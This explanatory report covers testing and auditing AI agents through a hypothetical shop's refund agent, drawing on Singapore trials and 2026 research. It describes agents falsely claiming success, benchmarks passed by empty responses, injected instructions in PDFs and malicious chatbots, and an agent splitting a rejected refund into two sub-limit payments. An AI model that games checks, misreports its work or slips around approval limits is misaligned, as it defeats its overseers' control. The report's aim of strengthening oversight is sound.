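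The chatbot refused an indirect request for forbidden data in a new session but complied when the same request followed several legitimate questions. Neither the longer conversation nor the indirect wording was enough by itself to cause the leak, so a test that varied only one of them would have missed it. The chatbot also sometimes revealed restricted data when it corrected mistakes in partly correct information offered by a tester.

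After CDL made changes, Knovel repeated the tests. The access controls now worked, but the chatbot refused to explain how it reached its answers, although it had explained them properly before. Testers can find this kind of damage only by repeating tests that the system has already passed. The exercise took about 240 hours of Knovel's time and 50 of CDL's. Knovel showed how the controls could fail but gave no leak rate.

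The refund agent needs a similar grid of customers and orders. A customer should be able to discuss her own order but learn nothing about another customer's, even after ten friendly messages about delivery times.

### Computer-use agents in Singapore's public services

In August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies began a four-month trial of agents that operate websites much as a person would. *AI Agents* (2026), a summary by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), describes three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing chatbots for safety, and helping people apply for social assistance.

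For the website checks, testers planted inactive pages, filler text and incorrect web addresses, and the agent identified them. Planting defects gives testers a known list to compare with the agent's report, but it doesn't show how well the agent finds faults the testers didn't anticipate.

The chatbot tests used prompts based on real attacks in different languages, lengths and formats. The agent handled the languages and formats well, but it worked from screenshots and had trouble copying longer responses accurately. This could mislead anyone who grades the copied text instead of the original. Testers also built a malicious chatbot that told the agent to visit other web addresses, and the agent sometimes did.

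In the social assistance trial, testers checked whether the agent could leave out personal details that an application didn't need. IMDA reports that the agent included unnecessary details in a significant number of cases, but gives no percentage. The agent's written reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to submit everything it had been given.

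A test of task completion would pass a complete application even if it included too much personal information. The shop could test for this with a claim in which the customer mentions an illness, then check whether the agent copies it into the courier's booking. IMDA suggests improving the agent's instructions, which may help. The shop could also leave free-text fields out of the courier's form, so the agent has nowhere to enter the illness.

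### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives the same answer. The test therefore supports the claim that the agent fails in at most about 1% of runs. At 10,000 runs a month, that still allows about 100 failures. The true number may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it. The shop would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one failure a month.

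The bound also applies only to the mix of claims in the test. If one claim in a thousand is a split refund, a random sample of 300 claims has a 74% chance of containing none. The shop therefore needs separate tests of rare but costly cases. Three hundred clean runs on different split refunds would support a 1% bound for split refunds, whatever their share of all claims.

Repeats of one case are not independent. Suppose the shop tests 30 claims ten times each. An agent that misreads a claim once is more likely to misread it again, and if every claim either always passes or always fails, the ten repeats add nothing. The shop then has 30 observations instead of 300, and the upper bound rises to about 10%. A standard correction covers the cases in between:

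n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of repeats per case, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between cases. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent ones, so the upper bound is roughly 5%. But if every run passes, the results don't vary, so the auditor can't estimate ρ from them and has to take it from earlier tests or assume the worst case.

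Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, running each task five times. Depending on the configuration, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between score bands (pass, partial or fail) across the five runs. The paper also examined 84 recorded passes and classed only 19 as trusted. For the other 65, the result was unstable, the grader didn't reproduce it, the agent hadn't earned it, or the agent had made a serious false claim about it. Some of those 65 may still be correct, because a pass also lost its trusted status if nobody could rerun the grader.

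A large sample can't make up for an unrealistic test environment. In earlier tests, Singapore AISI noticed that agents tended to treat a scenario as artificial when it contained addresses such as bob@example.com. For the joint test, the two institutes used more realistic data and tools, and a second model that played the user. This model sometimes invented details and misled the agent.

The two institutes ran the same 11 scenarios, but the strongest model was fully correct and fully safe in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in set-up and in the software around the model. Either figure would therefore be a poor prediction of the model's results at a company with a different set-up.

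Simulated tools can also behave differently from real ones. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked 34 tools across four benchmarks, all meant to change data, and confirmed seven defects. In a clinical benchmark, one tool reports saving a record but saves nothing, and the grader accepts the report as evidence. If the shop's test payment tool did this, a perfect score would show only that the agent had requested the right payments.

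### Distorted benchmark scores

Published benchmarks can misstate how well an agent performs, which matters to a team that may want to rely on them because it can't run thousands of tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they judged success, and seven had flaws in their tasks. These flaws could make scores too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms, as when an agent that deserves 20% scores 40%. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, some tasks were deliberately impossible, and the benchmark counted an empty response as a correct refusal. As a result, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

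The problem has persisted beyond those benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reported 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks, and near-perfect scores on nine of them with no tasks solved. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 results from four benchmarks and found that 18.5% of the verdicts were wrong. The error rate was 9.8% for τ²-bench's retail tasks and 30.5% for LiveMCPBench, which uses a model as judge. Over 23 full runs of the same set-up, LiveMCPBench's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% because both the agent's behaviour and the judge's verdicts varied.

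Scores can also be too low. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures and found that 15.3% were scored wrongly. In most of these, the grader had rejected a valid result. In the rest, the task was impossible, for instance because a website demanded proof that the visitor was human. The review covered only failures, so it did not measure how often agents pass when they should fail.

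The shop can check its tests with little effort by running two dummy agents through them, one that does nothing and one that pays every claim in full. If either gets a good score, the tests need repair. A person should also complete each task by hand to confirm that it is possible and that the grader accepts a correct solution.

### State checks, people and models as graders

A state check compares the records after a run with the expected result. It suits payments because it doesn't rely on the agent's own report of what it did, but the expected result can be wrong or incomplete. In one τ²-bench task that Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred her to a human without making either return, and passed because the expected result was an unchanged database. In another task, the agent correctly gave the cost of a customer's remaining flights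 as $708, but failed because the expected answer was $1,628, which included flights the customer had asked to cancel.

A check of the final state can also miss rules the agent broke along the way. Im cites research on τ²-bench's airline tasks that found 8% to 17% of data-changing calls violated policy even though the final state was correct. The refund agent's grader should therefore check the order of the steps as well as the payment.

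People can judge cases that a fixed rule doesn't cover, but they are slow. The review by Vaghasiya and colleagues took about 10.8 minutes per task. At that pace, reviewing 300 test runs would take 54 hours, and reviewing a month of 10,000 refunds would take 1,800 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, a first round of review raised 147 suspected problems, and a second round, which tried to refute them, confirmed 85.

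Models are cheaper judges, but their consistency can make them look more accurate than they are. Im's judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the state check on only 56.2%. Human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11 conversations. The judge passed at least ten of these, and a stronger judge passed six. When the stronger judge also received the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations.

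A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. The rule relied on having the right answer in advance, which a shop has in testing but usually lacks in live use. Eleven cases are also too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also found that judges had trouble detecting when agents falsely claimed success on τ²-bench. It measured this with AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5. No combination of judge and instructions exceeded 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification.

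LLM judges do better in some settings. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge for each of four sets of phone tasks was right about 88% to 95% of the time. These judges could still miss that a task had succeeded when the change wasn't visible on the screen. Singapore AISI's human reviewers disagreed with its model judge on 6% of correctness scores but 18% of safety scores. The judge sometimes treated looking at sensitive data as a violation even when the agent hadn't disclosed any.

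Before relying on a judge, the shop can plant errors in correct runs and compare the judge's verdicts on the altered and original versions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) gave a small model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of error, the model appeared to catch 34% to 76%. But these errors didn't change the reply, so the model received the same text for the clean runs and flagged them just as often, making its net detection rate zero. When the same model was instructed to check every step, it caught all the errors of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

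For the refund agent, state checks and fixed rules should decide whether a payment was right. A model judge can assess whether the email was clear and polite, once the shop has compared its verdicts with human verdicts on the shop's own cases. People should review a random sample of runs and every run on which the other graders disagree. IMDA likewise suggests testing different parts of the workflow with different methods and also assessing the workflow as a whole.

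### Staged release and monitoring

IMDA recommends limiting an agent's first users, its tools or the systems it can reach. In October 2025, GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced two AI coding assistants. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and tested the safeguards by having people attack them. The second phase gradually adds developers in other agencies, then contractors.

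The shop could start by letting the agent propose refunds while staff still decide and pay every claim. This tests the agent on real customers, whom a simulation can't fully reproduce, but it doesn't test the payment step. Next, the agent could pay claims of up to 50 euros for a small share of customers, and later claims of up to 200 euros for everyone. Before each stage, the shop should decide which results would stop the rollout, because a team that has already announced a launch date will find it easy to excuse a few bad refunds.

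Once the agent is live, software can compare every payment with the approval rule and the staff's decisions. Random checks by people can find problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but they easily miss rare ones. If 10 of 10,000 refunds in a month are wrong, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. IMDA therefore suggests adding automatic alerts for events such as repeated tool calls or unusual behaviour, and deciding in advance how to respond to each one. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require halting the agent until someone investigates.

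An alert is useless if nothing acts on it. The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had a model judge and an automatic quality gate. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of them. The gate did not use the judge's scores and reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A tester can find this kind of fault by planting an error in a run that resembles live use and checking whether the alert reaches a person.

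Changes to a system weaken the evidence from earlier tests. IMDA lists triggers for a new review, including a model update, a modified tool, worse performance and new legal requirements. It allows a lighter review for minor changes such as refined prompts. But changing a prompt can have a large effect, as firmer booking instructions did for the clinic team that Paliskara and colleagues tested. Even a light review should therefore rerun the core tests, including those the old version passed.

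### Testing the people who approve

If staff approve whatever the agent proposes, the approval step adds delay without adding safety. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

A low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the agent is good. Both shops below reject 20 of 1,000 proposed refunds:

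| | Good agent, careful staff | Poor agent, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 0 | 80 |

If staff reject many of the agent's proposals, they may be catching many errors or turning down good proposals. If the rejection rate falls after a model update, the agent could be making fewer errors, or staff could be trusting it more.

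Response times give limited evidence of whether a reviewer has examined a case. Someone who approves a refund in three seconds can't have read a two-page complaint, but three seconds may be enough to check a clear photo of a broken cup. A long response time might only mean that the reviewer took a break. The auditor should compare times for cases of similar difficulty and look for changes over a shift, such as much faster approvals in the last hour.

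Planted errors, which IMDA's list of indicators doesn't include, measure directly what the other two show only indirectly. The shop adds proposals it knows are wrong to the approval queue and counts how many the staff reject. It should tell staff that it does this, without saying when, and make sure an approved planted error never leads to a real payment. The errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes and be rare, because staff who see a fake in every tenth case will read more carefully than they normally would. The shop also needs comparable correct proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Mohammadi needed clean runs for the same reason.

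If staff catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% margin of roughly 60% to 86%. The auditor can then estimate how often the agent's real proposals are wrong:

q = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

Here r is the override rate on real proposals, d is the detection rate, and f is the share of correct proposals that staff reject. With r = 2%, d = 75% and f = 1%, about 1.4% of the proposals are wrong. Staff miss a quarter of these, so the shop pays three or four wrong refunds for every 1,000 proposals. Zhang and colleagues discuss the same formula for automated graders and warn that it breaks down when the grader flags nothing, as it also does for a reviewer who has never rejected a refund.

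## What must an agent record for an auditor to judge it?

Suppose the shop's bank asks in June whether a member of staff approved a 240-euro refund in March. The auditor has to work from what the shop stored at the time, because tests from before release cover other runs.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the agent followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened and judging it. If the shop's system isn't auditable, even an excellent auditor can't tell the bank who approved the refund.

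### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write a complete verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated rule, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection against changes to the record. For the March refund, the agent paid 240 euros (s) after a claim for damaged goods and a staff approval (c). The payment complied with the approval rule (ν), the refund agent requested it and a named employee approved it (r), and the shop holds a signed record of all this (σ). Each part has two measures:

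| Part | What the auditor needs to know | Main measure | Further measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Average share of the necessary fields present for each recorded action |
| Context | What led up to it | Share of the run's phases that appear in the record | Number of steps, or amount of time, in the missing phases |
| Compliance | Whether it followed the rules | Share of rules that the record can decide | Time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
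| Responsibility | Who or what caused it | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task | Average length of the recovered chain |
| Integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Level of protection, from none to signed entries | Time needed to verify the record |

An agent's records can easily omit the context of its actions. Suppose staff reject the 240-euro refund, and the agent then makes two payments of 120 euros, each below the approval limit. A log of only completed payments would show two ordinary refunds. If the log also included the rejection, the auditor would see that the agent had got around it.

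Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of these measures meet thresholds that the organisation chooses, but don't say what the thresholds should be. The shares also can't be calculated from the log alone, because knowing that the log covers four of five actions requires knowing that there were five. A tester knows the total in a prepared test, but in live use the shop needs another source for it, such as its bank statement.

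### How one missing field leaves a rule undecidable

The March refund involved five relevant actions: the order lookup, the policy lookup, the approval, the payment and the email. Suppose the log contains all of them except the approval, and the payment entry has no field for who approved it. The shop wants to check three rules:

1. A refund never exceeds the price of the order.
2. The agent reads the returns policy before it pays.
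3. A member of staff approves any refund above 200 euros before the agent pays it.

The entries contain the price, the amount and the times, so the auditor can decide the first two rules but not the approval rule.

Action coverage = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

Decidability = 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 67%

The log would look the same whether the refund followed the approval rule or broke it. Nian and colleagues therefore treat "undecidable" as a separate outcome. An auditor who reported only that the log contains no violations would wrongly suggest that the shop had followed the rule.

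A larger log with the same fields doesn't help. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule needs a certain field, and none of the entries that could settle the rule contains it, the record can't decide the rule. In their notation, a record can decide a rule π only if

F_π ⊆ ⋃ F̂(sᵢ)

where F_π is the set of fields the rule needs and F̂(sᵢ) is the set of fields that the record preserves about step i. The union covers all the steps that could help settle the rule. A field that is missing for every one of those steps is also missing from the union, so the condition fails. If the shop processed 10,000 refunds a month in this way, it would have 40,000 log entries and still be unable to decide the approval rule.

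Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definition. The result also treats the necessary fields as fixed, although they can vary from case to case. An auditor doesn't need the approval field to clear a 140-euro refund, because the rule doesn't require approval for that amount. The auditor does need it to judge refunds above 200 euros, which the rule is meant to control.

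The shop can use the result before release by listing the fields each rule needs and checking that the log will contain them. The auditor should also name any undecidable rules, because the percentage weights every rule equally and would still be 67% if the only undecidable rule were about the greeting in the email.

Missing approvals are a problem in practice too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that replayed existing agent logs through software that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checks caught most chains of attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Nag and colleagues don't mention approvals in the list of fields for their audit tool, but they do include both the user's original request and the prompt the model received, which helps an auditor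 see whether something changed the request on the way.

Nian and colleagues analyze only rules that software can check from recorded fields. To check a rule that the agent must not disclose anything that could identify a customer, someone must also judge what the disclosed text reveals.

### Before release, during a run and afterwards

Making an agent auditable takes work before release, during a run and afterwards. Before release, a reviewer can read the code and find, for example, that the payment tool writes no log entry. During a run, the harness can hold an action for approval and record it as it happens. Afterwards, an auditor can combine the surviving records of several companies, but can't recover a field that none of them captured. Nian and colleagues offer evidence for each stage.

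For the period before release, they cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. These findings measure auditability only indirectly, since a tool's security does not determine how much it logs. Some may also be false alarms. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it reported 680 findings, and automatic sorting set aside 615 as probable false alarms. The rate may differ for the six projects, where 134 findings had the scanner's highest level of confidence.

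Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, provides the evidence for the run itself. It scans the values in the call, applies the organisation's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It also writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so these delays are small by comparison, although waiting for a person's decision would take much longer.

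Aegis stopped all 48 prepared attacks, but by the rule of three, it could still miss about 6% of similar attacks. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the refund agent would trigger 600 false alarms a month if it made 50,000 harmless calls. Aegis records which component made a call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor can tell which agent wrote which part of a text when the logs are gone. Their method slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words during generation, leaving a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 22% to 24% on attribution to agents, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The pattern has to be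 in place before anything goes wrong, and it can't show whether a payment happened or followed a rule.

All three tools come from the same research group, and Nian and colleagues haven't combined them in a full audit of one deployed system. Their results make it plausible that each tool can work, but don't show that a shop could obtain all five parts of a verdict.

### What hash chains and signatures can show

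A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the March refund from 240 to 190 euros to hide that it needed approval, that entry's fingerprint changes. It then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so the auditor can see that someone altered the log.

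A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints. Digital signatures make this harder, because only someone with a secret key can sign an entry, while anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But if the shop holds the secret key, it can also sign a rewritten log. The auditor should therefore regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint. Agent Flight Recorder, a logging system that Shah and Kathrotia describe, can post fingerprints on a public ledger. An outside copy also helps reveal if someone has cut off the end of the log, because the shorter chain would otherwise look valid.

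Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that the operator can't rewrite the stored records. This is reasonable if the shop operating the agent is worried about the agent or a dishonest customer, but not if the bank is worried about the shop.

An entry can have a valid signature and still be false. In one of the public workflows that Deng, Lu and colleagues tested, the rejection branch wrote "Approved" into the record. A hash chain would have preserved this false entry. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line of text made a simple check of where information came from miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to the call that requested it solved that problem, because the harness no longer relied on claims in the text about its source.

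A valid chain doesn't prove that the log is complete either. If the agent makes a payment without going through the harness, the payment leaves no entry and the chain has no gap. The auditor can look for missing payments by comparing the log with the bank's records. Signing an old log doesn't rule out earlier changes, because the signature protects the entries only from that point on.

### Records of what passes between steps

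A log of tool calls shows that the agent made a payment, but may not show why the model believed that staff had approved it. The model might have read this in a customer's PDF, a summary of an earlier conversation or a note in memory. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose keeping a record each time information moves between the model's context, the history of the run, long-term memory and the outside world. They identify eight such transfers:

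| Transfer | What could go wrong with a refund | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside content | A customer's PDF contains hidden instructions | The source, trust level and hash of each piece of text |
| Assembling the prompt | The harness loads an outdated rule file | Hashes of the rules, tool descriptions and memories |
| Shortening the context | A summary leaves out that the customer wants a replacement | The instructions kept and dropped, with a link to the full text |
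| Writing to memory | The agent saves a claim from the PDF as a fact | The source of the claim, its trust level and who or what saved it |
| Merging memories | "The customer says staff approved it" becomes "staff approved it" | The original entries and the authority of each source |
| Taking an action | One approval leads to two payments | The values in the call, the approval number and how often the agent has used it |
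| Undoing a run | The shop restores its database, but the model's server keeps part of the cancelled run | Identifiers for the restored data and the server's stored state |
| Delegating a task | A helper agent receives payment access it doesn't need | The task, data and permissions passed on, and the result |

Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that several of these failures are common in tests. On one test suite, software that shortened conversations kept an average of 17% of the user's constraints. When memory systems merged notes, they lost limits on a source's authority in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. After a run was undone, data left on the model's server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the cancelled text.

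Each record also contains identifiers for inputs and outputs, so an auditor can trace a payment back through a memory note to the PDF it came from. Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with planted faults. With full records, their software detected the fault and found the step that caused it in 98.3% of the faulty runs, with no false alarms. With only a log of tool calls, it did both in 16.7%. When the records left out the links between inputs and outputs, it found the right step in 48.3%.

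These results show the extra fields can help, but the 98.3% figure probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of faults their records are designed to reveal, and they haven't yet tested the system broadly on live agents. Some checks also need a second model, for example to judge whether a summary kept the meaning of an instruction it reworded. That model can also make mistakes or follow malicious text.

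### An inventory of the agent's components

IMDA recommends a central list of agents that shows who owns each one and what it may do. To judge the March refund, the auditor also needs to know which model, instructions and payment tool the agent was using in March, and the version of each.

Software companies use a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and what they depend on. A similar list for AI adds models and other AI components. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such lists are not enough because they don't show how an agent used a component in a particular run. For example, a list might include the payment tool and the customer notes but not show that a false note led to a payment.

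The paper proposes Agent-BOM, a graph that links an inventory of an agent's components to a record of each run. The inventory layer contains the models, instructions, tools, code and stored memories. The run layer contains the goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. An auditor starts with something suspicious, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks facts such as permissions and approvals. The auditor could then distinguish a payment that a customer legitimately requested from the same payment triggered by an instruction hidden in a PDF.

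The researchers built a version for OpenClaw and used it to reconstruct four attack scenarios covering ten types of risk. This is encouraging, but four prepared scenarios can't show how often the method would miss an attack. The parts of the graph that describe reasoning also depend partly on the model's own account of its decisions, which may not reflect how it made them.

An inventory can also become incomplete during a run. The OpenClaw scan by Nian and colleagues found an add-on with instructions for the agent to download code from the internet and run it immediately. The inventory could list the add-on but miss the downloaded code. The shop could block such downloads or record the exact code before running it. Nian and colleagues suggest that each add-on come with at least a signature, a version and a statement of its permissions, but the right minimum is still an open question.

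### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a full record, it can be hard to tell where a run went wrong. Suppose one agent reads the purchase date correctly, a second copies it wrongly, and a third refuses the refund because of the wrong date. The mistake becomes visible only at the refusal, although the second agent made it earlier.

The Who&When benchmark tests whether software can find such steps. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, experts marked the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have let the run succeed. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of the first three methods found the exact step in 14.2% of cases. The best result on all 184 runs now appears to be 52.7%, from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

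DeFA maps how later steps use information from earlier ones, then traces how suspected errors spread. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, another agent misread it at step 16, and the team gave the wrong total at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

The right step is harder to find in longer runs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports finding it in 54.0% of the 126 mostly shorter runs, but in only 31.0% of the 58 longer ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% and 32.8%. In its comparison, choosing a step at random would succeed 19.1% of the time on the shorter runs and 4.2% on the longer ones. The three original methods scored 16% to 18% on the shorter runs, no better than chance.

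Knowing where information came from helps only a little. On the longer runs, Guo and colleagues' model scored 24.1% when it read the run without extra evidence, 27.6% when it also received a map of which steps relied on which, and 31.0% when the software also checked whether each step had used its source correctly. With only 58 of these runs, the full improvement is four more correct answers, but the shorter runs show a similar pattern.

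With the same model, DeFA found the exact step 52.7% of the time, compared with 17.9% for a simple method that reads the whole run at once. But the simple method came within three steps 68.5% of the time, close to DeFA's 71.7%. An auditor who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain less from DeFA than the exact-step scores suggest.

Identifying the responsible agent is also easier than identifying the exact step. DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that one agent can act many times, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step. If a shop has only one refund agent, identifying that agent gives an auditor no new information.

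Planted errors can make these methods look much better. In runs of a system called Magentic-One, Guo and colleagues found 80.9% of the decisive steps when researchers had planted the error, compared with 31.0% when the runs had failed naturally. The natural failures were also longer, which may explain some of the gap. They also had to remove information that gave away the planted step from 636 of 811 runs. Otherwise, a method could score well by using that information instead of diagnosing the failure.

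A stronger general-purpose model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested its method with five models and found no clear link between general ability and accuracy. On the shorter runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 51.6% of the steps and GPT-5.6 Sol found 42.1%. The paper also tested the method on 50 telecommunications runs in which a user had complained, which is closer to the shop's situation. The method found at least one true cause in 47% of those runs, but on average only about 20% of the steps it named were true causes.

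An auditor should therefore use these tools to decide where to look first, then test whether the suspected step caused the failure by correcting it and running the case again. Knowing which step caused the failure doesn't settle who is responsible for it. If an agent misread a date and the shop had no check for such errors, the agent made the decisive mistake, but the shop may still be responsible for the missing check.

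### Privacy, storage and completeness

A complete record can contain a lot of personal information, including messages, bank details and mentions of illness. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep to what they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't offer a tested solution.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing identifiers with keyed hashes, which are fingerprints made with a secret key. The same customer number always produces the same fingerprint, so an auditor can see that two refunds went to one customer without learning who it was. If the hashes were made without a key, someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible customer number and look for a match. An auditor still needs the original text to judge whether a summary left out an important request, and the shop can keep that text separately with restricted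 access.

Memory makes it harder to delete old data. Shah and Kathrotia say the part of a conversation that led to a memory note must remain available for as long as the note exists, or nobody can trace the note to its source. If the shop keeps a note about a customer's complaints for three years, it also has to keep the messages the note came from for three years. Deleting both sooner protects the customer better, but makes it harder for the auditor to explain past decisions that relied on the note.

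Text records need little space. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, so if each refund involved 20 transfers, 10,000 refunds a month would produce about 105 megabytes. The original messages and documents would take more. Recording an agent that works from screenshots takes much more space. Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes per thousand transfers, or tens to hundreds of gigabytes a month for the shop. Screenshots can also show other customers' details. The shop can crop or redact them, but that may remove something the auditor later needs.

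Recording only a sample of runs would save space but might miss the disputed refund. Partial records can also weaken controls. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a system could block leaks from shared memory only if it had recorded 75% to 90% of the links between stored information and its sources.

The auditor doesn't have to read everything the shop records. In three of four comparisons, Guo and colleagues found the decisive step at least as often by checking only the most relevant 13% to 23% of transfers as by checking all of them. The shop could keep complete records of approvals, payments and changes to memory, and use software to select which ones a person should read. For routine order lookups, the shop could store a hash and a link to the order database, as long as the database keeps the version the agent saw.

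## How far do published audit frameworks reach agents?

Published frameworks for auditing AI cover parts of what an agent audit needs. Most describe a review that people carry out at long intervals, largely from documents. The refund agent's model, policy files and tools could all change in the week after such a review. Several proposals from 2026 would therefore make assurance continuous, with software renewing the verdict using evidence from the agent's operation. This is sensible, but the tests so far mostly use examples that the proposers built themselves.

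### Thirteen frameworks on one scale

Lupo and colleagues searched for frameworks described as supporting the audit or assurance of AI systems, and found 20,973 records. They removed 1,904 duplicates, screened the other 19,069 and assessed 124 articles in full. They rejected 111, mainly because the articles were about using AI to carry out audits. That left thirteen frameworks, which date from 2020 to 2024.

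They scored each framework from 0 to 5 on three things. Governance is how it turns obligations into claims, risks and thresholds. Operations is what evidence it gets from the running system. Audit is how it turns that evidence into a verdict. The levels are roughly the same for all three:

| Level | What the framework provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No defined process |
| 1 | Principles or checklists, with evidence in documents |
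| 2 | Defined risks, controls or stages, but people still collect the evidence by hand |
| 3 | Formats or interfaces that let software read some of the evidence |
| 4 | Reusable thresholds, a continuous flow of evidence and rules for calculating a verdict |
| 5 | Results that organisations can share, and audits that AI agents carry out |

A framework gets credit only for what it supplies. For example, advice to keep a risk register counts only if the framework also defines what the register looks like.

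Lupo and colleagues sort the frameworks into three groups. One group, the process-heavy frameworks, describes how people carry out an audit. It includes SMACTR, a procedure for a company's internal auditors that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). The name comes from its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. For the refund agent, the auditors would start with an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They would then interview the people who built it, record who was responsible for what, and collect the documents on its model and data. Next, they would try to make the agent fail and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. Finally, they would compare the results with the shop's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a report.

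The interviews could reveal that staff approve refunds on their phones between other tasks, which no log would show. But SMACTR's tests describe the system only at the time of the audit, and auditors would have to repeat much of the work for every new model.

Principle-heavy frameworks set out what an organisation should consider. The NIST framework gives the shop a vocabulary for finding, measuring and managing risks, but no procedure for turning the measurements into a pass or a fail. NIST wrote it as guidance on managing risk, so the framework's score of 0 for audit is weak evidence of how well it does that job.

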